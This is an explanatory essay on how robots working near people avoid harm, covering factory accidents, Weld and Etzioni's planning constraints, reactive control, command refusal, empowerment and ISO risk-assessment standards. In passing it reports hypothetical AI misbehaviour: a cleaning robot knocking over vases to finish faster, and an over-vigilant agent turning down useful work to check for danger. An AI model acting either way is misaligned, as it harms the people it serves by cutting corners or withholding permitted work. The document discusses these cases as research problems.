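# Safety requirements for robots working near humans: can a robot avoid harm without general intelligence?

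## What counts as harm from a robot, and what counts as general intelligence?

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that aims to keep people from being hurt around machines that move by themselves. It began in factories, with heavy, fast machines that could not detect people, and now extends to warehouses, hospitals, pavements and homes. Most of its methods are simple, such as a barrier that keeps people out or a sensor that makes the machine slow or stop when it detects someone. How we define harm and intelligence strongly affects whether methods like these are enough, or whether a robot would need something close to human understanding to work safely among people.

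### The death of Robert Williams

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where an automated system moved parts in and out of storage racks. On January 25, 1979, he climbed into the racks while the system was live, and a one-ton transfer vehicle struck and killed him. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists his death as the first and says he went in to fetch parts by hand because the system had slowed down. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987) dates the accident a day later and says he was investigating a malfunction on the third level when the vehicle hit him from behind.

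His family sued Litton, the manufacturer. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, they claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton argued that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lockout, which keeps the machinery still while someone is inside, was on. The courts rejected Litton's claim on points of indemnity law, so they did not have to decide whether Ford had broken that agreement. On either side's account, the missing protection was simple. Using a lockout, or a sensor that stopped the vehicle when something stood in its path, would probably have saved Williams, and neither would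 have needed to understand what he was doing there.

Over the following years the usual remedy was to fence robots off, but fences did not always protect workers. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan. He hopped over the fence around a robot instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. In July 1984 a robot in an American die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole. He had fifteen years' experience in die-casting and had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, reports that he had apparently gone over, through or around the safety rail, presumably to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot caught him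 in a spot he seems to have thought safe.

NIOSH recommended gates that stop the robot when opened, with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors as a backup to detect anyone who crosses the barrier another way. It also recommended diagnostic instruments that work from outside the robot's range, so that fewer people would need to enter it. An American standard for industrial robots followed in 1986, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited both the standard and the NIOSH alert in its guidelines.

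A fence suits a job that people have no part in while it runs. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, and for a welding arm among them the arrangement still makes sense. It makes none for a cart in a hospital corridor or a vacuum cleaner in a living room, where sharing the space is the job. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and sales of consumer robots at 34.2 million. Full-size humanoids accounted for about 7,000. For service robots, the 

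CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* concludes that keeping workers away from robots can no longer be the main approach to safety. Some humanoids are still kept behind barriers, though. BMW used a humanoid to place sheet-metal parts for welding at its South Carolina plant in 2025, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that BMW's account of the pilot includes additional barriers and partitions.

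### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers define harm, hazard and risk more strictly than everyday speech does. ISO 12100, the international standard on the safe design of machinery, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health (quoted in Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). A hazard is a potential source of harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) lets engineers name a hazard by its origin or by the expected injury, such as a crushing hazard, a toxic hazard or a fire hazard. The IEC (2013) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

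At the Ford plant, the moving vehicle was the hazard and Williams's fatal injury was the harm. The risk depended on how often someone climbed in while the system was live and how badly a one-ton machine could injure them. A fence makes injury less likely but no less severe. A light, soft robot does roughly the opposite. NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit to make contact safer, according to the Czech outlet SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. It will probably touch people far more often than a fenced arm does.

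The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the British product safety office, applies the term "hazard" to substances, processes and activities as well as products. A hazard can therefore be something other than the robot itself, such as a pan it leaves on a lit stove.

The scope of "harm" is less settled. An older machinery standard, ISO (1999), included damage to property. The draft revision of ISO 12100, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), leaves out risks to property, domestic animals and the environment. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) is much broader and includes privacy violations and offensive gestures among the dangers of a household robot. The definition affects whether a robot can avoid harm without general intelligence, because avoiding offence takes more understanding than avoiding breaking someone's wrist. It seems reasonable to count both injury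 and property damage as harm, with injury to people as the main concern. Offence and privacy violations matter too, but preventing them is a separate problem from keeping people unhurt.

### Reactive mechanisms, learned mechanisms and foundation models

The gates and light curtains on NIOSH's list are reactive mechanisms, meaning fixed links from a sensor reading to a protective action, with no planning and no model of the task's purpose. When someone opens the gate, a switch breaks a circuit and the robot stops. It stops in the same way for a technician, a dog or a falling box. Much of the appeal is that engineers can state in advance what the mechanism will do and then test it. The 1984 death shows the weakness of this approach. The gate's interlock may have been working properly, but the operator did not go through the gate, and no other presence sensor was operating.

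Engineers fit a learned mechanism to data instead of writing its behaviour by hand. It may be a detector, a monitor or a whole controller. A warehouse vehicle might use a camera and a network trained on images of people to slow for a crouching worker but not for a stack of boxes of the same height. But nobody can list in advance all the images the network will misclassify. Reactive and learned parts can also work in series, as when a trained network classifies the image and a fixed rule then stops the wheels.

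A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, and robots use such models to see, plan and act. The robot maker Figure tested one on chores such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes where its humanoids had never trained. According to the company's own figures, reported by Market Business News, the robots finished 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. This is an improvement in coping with new surroundings, but the completion rate measures usefulness and doesn't show how many of the failed attempts could have hurt someone.

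### General intelligence

There is no agreed definition of general intelligence. For this question, a workable one is the ability to understand and handle unfamiliar situations in most domains about as well as a person can.

One meaning of general intelligence is broad knowledge. A language model can correctly explain that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off a toxic gas, but a robot running on that model can still pour one into a bucket that holds the other if it doesn't recognise the bottle or doesn't connect the fact with the bucket. Sinha and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which a robot produces a plausible plan and then acts against it. They also describe a milder case, in which a robot picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips.

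Skill at one task is different from general intelligence. BMW's humanoid moved more than 90,000 components in about 1,250 hours, which is an achievement in repetition, but we can infer little from it about what the same machine would do in a nursery. Reliability is separate from both. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes general-purpose robots as artificial general intelligence "freed from the screen", but it also points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. Safety depends heavily on that reliability, and a simple machine may be more reliable than an intelligent one.

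A robot with many skills does not necessarily have general intelligence either. Sinha and colleagues call a robot "generalist" if it takes an instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor and acts on them. A machine could fit that description and still handle unfamiliar situations far worse than a person. General intelligence also does not guarantee safety. The operator who died in 1984 had general intelligence, training and warnings from his colleagues, but he misjudged which end of the robot was dangerous.

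### Three demands on a robot

"Avoid harm" bundles together demands of very different difficulty.

At a minimum, a robot must not injure people by striking, crushing, trapping or cutting them. The relevant facts are mostly the same for any task: where the person is, how fast the robot is moving and how hard it would press. Sensors can measure all of these. Stopping is usually a good response, although a robot that needs power to stay upright may fall on someone when it stops.

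It is harder to avoid causing harm through the results of a task. A robot can cook dinner without touching anyone but leave the stove on, or tidy a blanket onto a space heater. Each new thing the robot can do adds more such hazards, and stopping may not help, since a robot that freezes halfway through cooking leaves the flame burning. Restricting the robot's tasks is a simple way to avoid some of these hazards. SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks cooking on NEO at first. This means the robot cannot cook, but it removes a large group of hazards without giving the robot any understanding of fire.

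The most ambitious demand is that a robot prevent harm it did not cause, such as when a toddler heads for the stairs, gas leaks, or a person collapses in the next room. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, quoted in FMLink's *NIOSH publication explores working safely with robots*, requires this by forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction". A robot cannot meet this demand by stopping. It has to notice the danger, judge whether it is real, and choose an intervention that does not make things worse. Grabbing a toddler, for example, can injure the child.

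Whether a robot needs general intelligence may well depend on which of these demands it has to meet. The difficulty also varies within each demand. A smoke alarm, for example, is a very simple reactive mechanism that prevents harm it did not cause, but it cannot prevent harm in general. Much of the disagreement about robots and intelligence comes from whether people expect protection against a list of known dangers or against any danger that arises.

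### From physical to semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues sort harms differently, by the kind of judgement needed to avoid them. At one end is physical safety, which they define as keeping the robot and its environment out of an unsafe subset of physical states. Let *x* stand for the measurable state of the scene (joint angles, speeds, the position of a person's hand) and *U* for the set of states that engineers have marked dangerous, such as those in which the arm is moving fast and a person is within its reach. The robot is physically safe as long as *x* never enters *U*. This definition is general, and decades of control theory rely on it.

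At the other end is semantic safety, which depends on what things are and what they are for. The paper's examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. A blueberry in an adult's palm and one in an infant's may be almost identical geometrically. Sinha and colleagues doubt that adding "infant", "edible" and "choking size" to the state *x* would work in practice, because a state space that covers meanings as well as positions is extremely hard to define and nobody can list every common-sense constraint. Researchers have started to build benchmarks for such judgements, but when Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, most concentrated on physical safety.

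Cases between these extremes differ in how much context the judgement needs and how long the harm takes to appear. Recognising the danger of an arm swinging towards a face takes almost no context, and the harm is a fraction of a second away. Recognising the danger of the blanket on the heater requires knowing what a heater does, and the fire may take an hour. Cutting off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance and dangerous otherwise, and no camera image of the switch would show whether maintenance is under way. Gripping a container by a lid that someone loosened earlier is an intermediate case, because the danger is purely physical but the robot has to remember that the lid was loosened.

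Sinha and colleagues suggest that harms needing more context also tend to take longer to appear. Many of their examples fit this pattern, though they are hypothetical cases and not a sample of accidents, and the link looks weak. Water thrown on burning oil flares up at once, but a robot needs some knowledge of oil to avoid throwing it. A heavy box left jutting over the edge of a shelf may fall days later, but a robot could detect the problem from geometry alone. The range also doesn't match the three demands exactly. A care robot that lifts a patient by an arm with a healing fracture causes injury by contact, at a force that would be harmless to the other arm.

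Of the two axes, context makes harm harder to avoid for a robot without general intelligence, while delay makes it easier, because a harm that takes an hour to develop leaves time to run a slow model or ask a person. Companies already rely on people in this way. Tau Robotics sends humanoid cleaners into homes in San Francisco, and a trained operator steers each one remotely, according to ekriti's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*. NEO's owners can book a remote expert for chores the robot has not learned. The operators supply the general intelligence in these homes. But Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too often will overwhelm the people who answer. Nor can an operator react in time to an arm a tenth of a second from someone's face.

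## Why has avoiding harm been thought to need human-level understanding?

The remote operators behind some of today's home robots supply judgement that the machines lack. It is tempting to conclude that a robot will be safe among people only once engineers can build that judgement into it. The argument for this view has three steps:

1. Whether an action is harmful depends on its context, and there is no limit to the facts that might matter.
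2. Only general understanding, of the kind people have, can follow context without limit.
3. So a robot that reliably avoids harm needs general understanding.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the first step in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with a domestic robot that cooks the cat for dinner because it does not realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A cat and a rabbit bought for a stew are both meat and weigh about the same, but they differ in what they mean to the family. Russell proposed that machines start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by watching the choices people make. He thought this much easier than building a superintelligent machine, and he did not conclude that the robot must match a person. He also admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their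 choices are an imperfect guide to their values.

The blog Conscious Entities went further in 2016, in a post about a paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over vases to finish sooner, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. One remedy is to have the robot make the office match a description of the ideal one, with the rubbish gone and the chairs under the desks. But then it will also clear away papers that someone left out on purpose. The post concludes that a robot would need human-level understanding to know how people want their office in all possible circumstances.

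The same post concedes that a real office-cleaning robot could avoid the problem fairly easily if we expected less of it and gave it a narrower, more stereotyped job. That is a large concession, because the argument depends heavily on the word "every". A robot that only mops the corridor at night doesn't have to decide what to do with papers. People don't meet the standard either. One commenter mentioned a cleaner who mopped up an installation by the artist Joseph Beuys.

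### Asimov's First Law as a planning problem

Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 story, is the best-known demand that robots put human safety first. It forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless this would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the others.

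Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked what a programmer would have to write down for a machine to follow the First Law. They considered two machines that did what they were told. One, a construction robot, filled a pothole but left a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. The other, a software agent, freed up disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

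Weld and Etzioni's agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies two kinds of constraint. They decided against scoring how good or bad every outcome is, because the agent would then have to find the best plan and might have to examine every possible plan to do so.

The stricter kind, "dont-disturb", names a condition *C* that the agent must never make false. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the order arrives, and *W*₁ to *W*ₙ the states after each action in the plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every object that satisfied *C* in *W*₀ still satisfies it in all the later states. The agent doesn't have to fix violations that already existed in *W*₀.

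The weaker kind, "restore", lets the agent make *C* false temporarily, as long as *C* is true again at the end. It covers habits such as closing drawers and returning utensils to their place. An order overrides a restore constraint but never a dont-disturb constraint. If the only way to do a job leaves a drawer open, the agent does the job and leaves it open, but if it can free up disk space only by deleting valuable files, it must refuse.

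The agent's planner builds a plan one action at a time. Before adding an action, it works out the conditions under which any of the action's effects would violate any dont-disturb constraint. If such conditions exist, the planner must make one of four repairs.

Take a household robot with orders to clear a blanket off the sofa. Its owner has written a dont-disturb constraint for every piece of cloth: either the cloth is not on the heater, or the heater is off. The planner tries the action "put the blanket on the heater". This makes the first half of the constraint false, so the action breaks the constraint if the heater is on. The repairs then work as follows:

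- Disavow. If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action. Had the blanket been lying on the lit heater when the order came, the robot could lift it and put it back there, because this adds no new violation.
- Confront. Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. Suppose the robot hangs the blanket on a rack beside the heater instead, and it will blow onto the heater only if the window is open. The planner adds a step to shut the window first.
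- Evade. The planner makes the other half of the constraint true, here by switching the heater off before the robot puts the blanket on it.
- Refuse. The planner drops the action and looks for another way to clear the sofa, such as putting the blanket in a cupboard. If it finds no safe way, the blanket stays where it is.

Once the planner has a safe plan, it adds clean-up goals for the restore constraints. Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner checks the clean-up actions too. In Weld and Etzioni's kitchen example, wiping the countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner either adds sweeping or has the robot catch the crumbs as they fall. They found that clean-up was often easy because most actions in a kitchen or on a computer are reversible.

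The safety check is also fast, with a running time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effects. None of these assumptions holds in a home. A child can switch the heater back on after the robot has left, and a robot that mistakes the heater for a side table will put the blanket on it without detecting any violation. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening these assumptions the most important problem they left open.

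Their planner has no concept of fire, but it avoids starting one because a person who understands fire wrote the constraint and described what each action does. This partly answers the argument from unlimited context, since the robot itself doesn't need to understand a harm when it acts, as long as somebody foresaw that harm. The planner will still allow the robot to cook the cat until someone writes a constraint about cats, and if the first step of the argument is right, the list of constraints will never be complete.

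### Robots that react without planning

Weld and Etzioni also considered making a purely reactive agent safe by carefully engineering how it responds to its surroundings. They objected that engineers would have to repeat this work for every goal the agent might pursue, and a general-purpose agent should handle many goals. They added that engineers would also have to rework the agent for each user if users had different notions of harm.

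In the mid-1980s, according to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, the dominant view was that a mobile robot needs separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. Rodney Brooks built a largely reactive robot at MIT that divided the work by behaviour instead. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, at level 2 it explores, and at level 7 it would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. Brooks built and debugged the bottom layer first, then left it unaltered while he added others on top. By 1986 he had finished levels 0 and 1 and had started on level 2.

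Level 0's only model of the world is a fresh map of the distances around the robot, made with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. One module treats each detected object as pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up these forces. If the total force is large enough, the robot moves in its direction. Another module halts the robot when something is directly ahead. Neither module has information about what the objects are.

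The robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything. Brooks added that the people moving near it had taken care to go slowly, and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might still cause a collision. A few hours with one robot among careful people is thin evidence, but it comes from a physical machine in a real room, where Weld and Etzioni's planner was never tested.

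Weld and Etzioni's two objections to reactive agents are weak for collisions. Brooks did not have to redo his robot's bottom layer for each goal, since the same layer worked whether the robot was standing still, wandering or heading for the far end of a room. People also mostly agree that a robot should not run them over, even if they disagree about how it should leave a desk. Both objections are much stronger when the harm comes from the task. Sonar can't detect that a blanket on a heater will catch fire, and a reactive rule about blankets would be one of a great many that a household robot needs. The second objection also partly applies to Weld and Etzioni's own approach, since users with different notions of harm will need different constraints, but editing a list of constraints is easier than re-engineering a controller.

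### Staying within conservative limits

The strongest reply to the argument is that even if its first step is right, and the boundary between harmful and harmless depends on unlimited context, a robot doesn't have to locate the boundary if it always stays well to the safe side of it.

Which situations are harmful depends on context, so a robot that operates right up to the edge of harm has to know the context. But engineers can look for a smaller set of situations that are harmless in every context they cannot rule out, and then keep the robot within that set. The robot then doesn't need to understand the context to avoid harm. Control theory has formal versions of such sets, with proofs that the robot stays inside them.

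A robot arm that is too slow and weak to injure even the frailest person in the building does not need to identify people with brittle bones. A robot that cooks only food from sealed, labelled packages will not cook a pet cat, even if it has no model of the cat's sentimental value.

Choosing *S* still takes general intelligence, because someone has to think of the frail visitor and the cat. But designers can do this before the robot is switched on, with time to run tests and study past accidents. The argument from unlimited context therefore shows at most that someone, not necessarily the robot, must understand the context.

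How well the reply works depends on how much the robot can still do inside *S*. It can do a lot if we only need to prevent harm by contact, because a few measurable quantities such as distance, speed and force cover most of the danger. But preventing harm through the task can shrink *S* to almost nothing. A robot forbidden to carry anything that could hurt someone in some context, even a blueberry, could carry very little. The reply works for tasks only when the job is so narrow that we can rule out most contexts in advance, as with a robot that delivers linen between two hospital wards.

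One objection is that this makes safety trivial, since a robot that never moves is harmless. The same point applies to Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, because an agent satisfies all of them by doing nothing. This is one way to see why, as they note, these constraints can never conflict with each other. Brooks's robot came close to doing nothing when only level 0 was running. It found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways.

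Safe robots can still be useful, though the objection does show that harmlessness alone is not enough as a specification. Brooks's robot did more at levels 1 and 2 while the modules that kept it from hitting things kept running. A hospital cart that stops for everyone still delivers the linen, but later. The objection is more serious for a general household helper, because people will buy it for the tasks that conservative limits would forbid. 1X, for example, will presumably face pressure from customers to lift its initial block on cooking. In practice, a bigger problem than uselessness is that makers will want to loosen the limits before they have anything to replace them with.

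### Harm through inaction

A robot can break the First Law by standing still when someone nearby is in danger. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a person from harming herself, and they point out that a computer that asks whether you really want to delete all your files is vigilant in a primitive way. They suggest labeling each constraint with whose actions it covers. If the label is "self", the agent watches only its own actions. If it is "Sam", the agent also tries to stop Sam from breaking the constraint and cleans up after him. If it is "everyone", the agent does this for all other agents.

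They then give three reasons to doubt their own suggestion. The agent has no representation of what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo his work or tidy up while he is still busy. Users would probably find it extremely annoying. And in a complex world that it cannot fully observe, the agent might turn down useful work to spend all its time checking for danger.

Conservative limits don't help here, because they restrict the robot's actions and this harm has another source. To follow the clause in full, a robot would have to predict what will happen to each person if it does nothing and if it takes each action available to it, then compare the results. The argument for human-level understanding is most convincing here. But the clause requires more than we require of most people or of any other machine. A narrower duty seems more reasonable, covering the dangers that the robot's own task creates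 and perhaps a short list of emergencies that it can detect reliably. A robot that has begun to lift a patient should have to finish the lift or lower the patient safely, and a robot in an elderly person's home could call for help after a fall. Neither duty requires a robot to watch for every way a person might get hurt.

### Refusing orders

A robot can cause harm by obeying an order. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (Scientific American, 2017), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, who worked on command refusal at Tufts University, imagine a distracted owner who tells a household robot to pour the olive oil. She means over the salad, but the robot is still in the kitchen and pours the oil onto a hot stove. In another example, a prankster sends a care robot to buy pizza while the elderly woman in its charge is asleep on a park bench.

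*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five conditions for a robot to check before it accepts an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be able to do it now, given its other goals. Its social role must also oblige it to obey the person giving the order, and the task must not violate any ethical or social norm.

In their paper, Briggs and Scheutz concentrate on the last two conditions, which they express as logical rules. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue it and is not permitted to decline. It is always permitted to decline an unsafe goal, meaning one that might harm any agent, including the robot. To identify unsafe goals, the robot needs rules about which actions cause harm in which circumstances, and Briggs and Scheutz wrote these by hand. The one they give in full is that moving a metre forward may harm the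 robot if there is no support ahead, unless someone has supplied an exception.

They tested the system on a table with a Nao, a humanoid robot that is 23 inches tall and weighs 9.5 pounds. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. When a person told it to walk forward near the table's edge, it activated its sonar, found no support ahead and declined. It stored that finding and, when the person repeated the order, declined again under the rule about unsafe goals. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted the promise as an exception, and at the next order it walked off the table into the person's arms. In other demonstrations it refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from someone who lacked the authority to give it.

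Briggs and Scheutz describe these as proof-of-concept interactions and call for more systematic tests. In their Scientific American article they admit that someone could have damaged the robot by promising to catch it and then letting it fall. It could not judge whether the person was honest. The robot was also protecting itself, not a person. To refuse the order to pour oil, it would need a rule about oil and hot surfaces and would have to recognise that it was still standing at the stove. The checklist is a sensible way to organise such judgements, but someone still has to supply the knowledge behind them, which is what the argument from unlimited context is about.

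A robot's refusal also protects people only if they heed it. In a separate experiment, Briggs and Scheutz had adults order a Nao to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, one of which it appeared to have just built. When the robot complied without complaint, every participant had that tower knocked down. When it protested, first in words and finally by kneeling and making a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 left the tower standing. People with more at stake might give way less often. The robot in the study also obeyed if a participant gave the order a fourth time. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) later argued that how a robot phrases a refusal matters, as well as whether it refuses.

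### Keeping people's options open

A robot may not need an explicit definition of harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, doubt that a robot could use one, since even lawyers argue over what counts as harm. They propose that robots instead protect people's "empowerment", a measure of how much a person's possible actions can change what that person will later perceive.

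Formally, empowerment is the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*′) over all the ways the person could choose actions. *A* is the person's sequence of actions over the next few time steps, *S*′ is what the person senses afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. Because it is a maximum, empowerment depends on what the person could do rather than what they are likely to do.

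If the outcome of every action is certain, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes they can reach. For example, a person on a grid might be able to stay put or take one step in any of four directions. In open space there are five possible outcomes, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner there are three, or about 1.6 bits. If a robot has pinned the person to the wall, there is only one, and empowerment is zero. A robot that chooses its actions to keep people's empowerment high will avoid trapping or injuring them, because both reduce what they can do.

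Under this approach, a robot can also act when stopping would be wrong. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a popular account of the research, points out that a care robot may have to catch a person who falls, which it could not do if it shut down whenever someone came near. A robot that protects empowerment would usually avoid pushing people, but it could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would not lock people up to keep them safe, because that would remove most of their options.

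To do all this, the robot has to find the person, work out what they can do and perceive, and predict the results. It must repeat this for each of its own possible actions, so computing time rises steeply with the number of possible actions and with how far ahead the robot looks. The robot doesn't need to understand language, but it does need a good predictive model of a person, which is hard to build.

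The evidence so far comes mostly from simulation. In one scene, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would block the beam and let the person through. In a computer game, a companion character combined the player's empowerment with its own. When enemies threatened both of them, it escaped first, because the player had more health left, and then killed the enemy that threatened the player, whereas Asimov's laws would have required it to protect the player first.

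Researchers have also used empowerment on a physical robot, but for a different purpose. Leu, Ristić-Durrant and Slavnić (2013) built a preliminary version of a robot that follows a human co-worker. Keeping its own empowerment high kept the robot away from walls and narrow passages where it might get stuck. According to Salge and Polani, the following behaviour was hard-coded and the robot's model did not cover what the human would do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether empowerment can protect people.

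The measure also seems to give the wrong result for some harms. Salge and Polani say that it is best suited to short-term interference, because a restriction now may benefit a person later, and the robot would have to look much further ahead to account for this. Opening a stair gate, for example, gives a toddler more places to go, and empowerment counts a place as an option whether or not it is wise to go there. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, although it would not jump. A robot would keep the gate shut only if its model of the toddler included how easily toddlers fall.

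Cooking the cat would barely change where its owner can go or what she can reach, so a robot that measures only her freedom of movement would detect almost no loss. Designers could add other things she perceives and cares about to the measure. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this choice determines which of a person's abilities the robot protects. To choose well, the designers would need to know that the cat matters to her.

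## What do safety standards and law require of robots near people?

Factories already use risk assessments to work out in advance what a robot could harm and how badly. ISO 12100 sets out the steps. The assessors describe how people will use the machine and might misuse it, list the hazards, estimate each risk, and reduce the risks that are too high. More specialised standards add requirements for particular kinds of machine, including robots.

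Safety standards are not laws, but companies often have to follow them anyway. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told a humanoid conference that companies have to comply once customers or regulators ask for certification. In the EU, following the relevant standard is the easiest way to show that a machine meets legal requirements.

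### A risk assessment for one robot cell

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to pick hot metal bolts off a conveyor and drop them into bins. A worker swaps full bins for empty ones, and about once a shift someone goes in to clear a jam. The risk assessment covers the whole cell, meaning the robot, its gripper, the conveyor, the bolts and the fence around them.

The assessors start with the hazards. The arm could crush somebody against a post, as in the 1984 death at the die-casting plant. The gripper could drop a bolt when the power fails, or throw one over the fence if it lets go mid-swing. A colleague outside could restart the robot while someone is still clearing the jam. The assessors also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker climbing the fence because the gate is on the far side. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the standard for robot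 cells, lists significant hazards. But ISO considers a complete list impossible because the hazards depend on the job; two similar robots can pose very different risks if one handles a hot bolt and the other a box of tissues.

Next, the assessors estimate each risk. One common method comes from ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of control systems. The assessors consider whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. For someone clearing a jam, being crushed by the arm would be serious, exposure is rare, and a fast arm is hard to dodge, so the required protection is grade d on a scale from a to e. If the worst likely injury were a bruise and the other answers stayed the same, grade b would be enough.

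The assessors then reduce the risks in a fixed order:

1. Design the hazard out. They move the post beyond the arm's reach, so that there is nothing to crush a person against. They choose a gripper that closes by spring, so that it keeps hold of the bolt when the power fails. They put the bins at the end of a chute outside the fence, and the worker who swaps them no longer has to go in.
2. Guard against what remains. They add a fence and a gate with a switch that stops the robot. They place the reset button outside, where whoever presses it can see the whole cell.
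3. Warn people about whatever risk is left, with signs, a flashing light, a handbook and training. Warnings come last because they depend on people noticing and remembering them.

Finally, they estimate the risks again and test the result, for example by opening the gate while the arm is at full speed and measuring how long it takes to stop.

The people who carry out this procedure have to understand a lot, including that bolts burn skin, that workers in a hurry take shortcuts, and that someone shoved against a post can be crushed. The finished cell can run without any of this knowledge.

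The assessment holds only for the cell the assessors had in mind. If the factory switches from bolts to metal bars that stick out half a metre past the gripper, the robot can hit someone who was previously out of reach. Neither the robot nor the gate will detect that the assessment is out of date, so a person has to notice and redo it. Such a change might happen a few times a year in a factory, but a household robot might pick up a pillow, a kettle and a kitchen knife within ten minutes, and nobody will carry out a new assessment for each.

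### How reliable a safety function has to be

The gate switch and its wiring carry out a safety function, a control-system function whose failure would raise the risk to people. The grades from a to e, called performance levels, each limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously per hour of operation. A failure is dangerous if it removes the protection, for instance if the robot keeps moving after the gate opens. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily does not count toward the limit.

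| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure per this many years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

A company running 1,000 level d safety functions around the clock should expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year. Most of them will hurt nobody, because a fault like a broken gate switch matters only if someone opens the gate before anyone finds it.

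Simple circuits can reach level d with ordinary parts. A single gate switch that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average reaches only level a. Suppose the gate has two of these switches, each able to stop the robot by itself, and a relay that compares them whenever the gate opens and blocks a restart if they disagree. If the gate opens every eight hours, both switches have to fail within the same eight hours to defeat the protection. That happens at a rate of (10⁻⁵)² × 8, or about 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is better than level e requires. But some causes, such as a coolant leak, can disable both switches together. If 2% of failures are of this kind, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts the gate at level d.

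This calculation works because engineers can measure how quickly switches wear out, and because two switches mostly fail independently. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in it is there from the first day and causes trouble whenever the wrong input arrives. A second computer running the same program gives little protection because it will make the same mistake. ISO 13849-1 therefore deals with software largely by regulating how engineers specify, write, review and test it. A short program that reads two switches is easy to check this way, but a neural network that detects people in images is harder to check, and proving that it is reliable enough is a research problem.

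A performance level also doesn't measure whether the safety function is the right one. A gate switch at level e would not have saved the operator in 1984, because he did not use the gate.

### The 2025 rules for industrial robots

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished cell. ISO published new editions of both in February 2025, the first since 2011.

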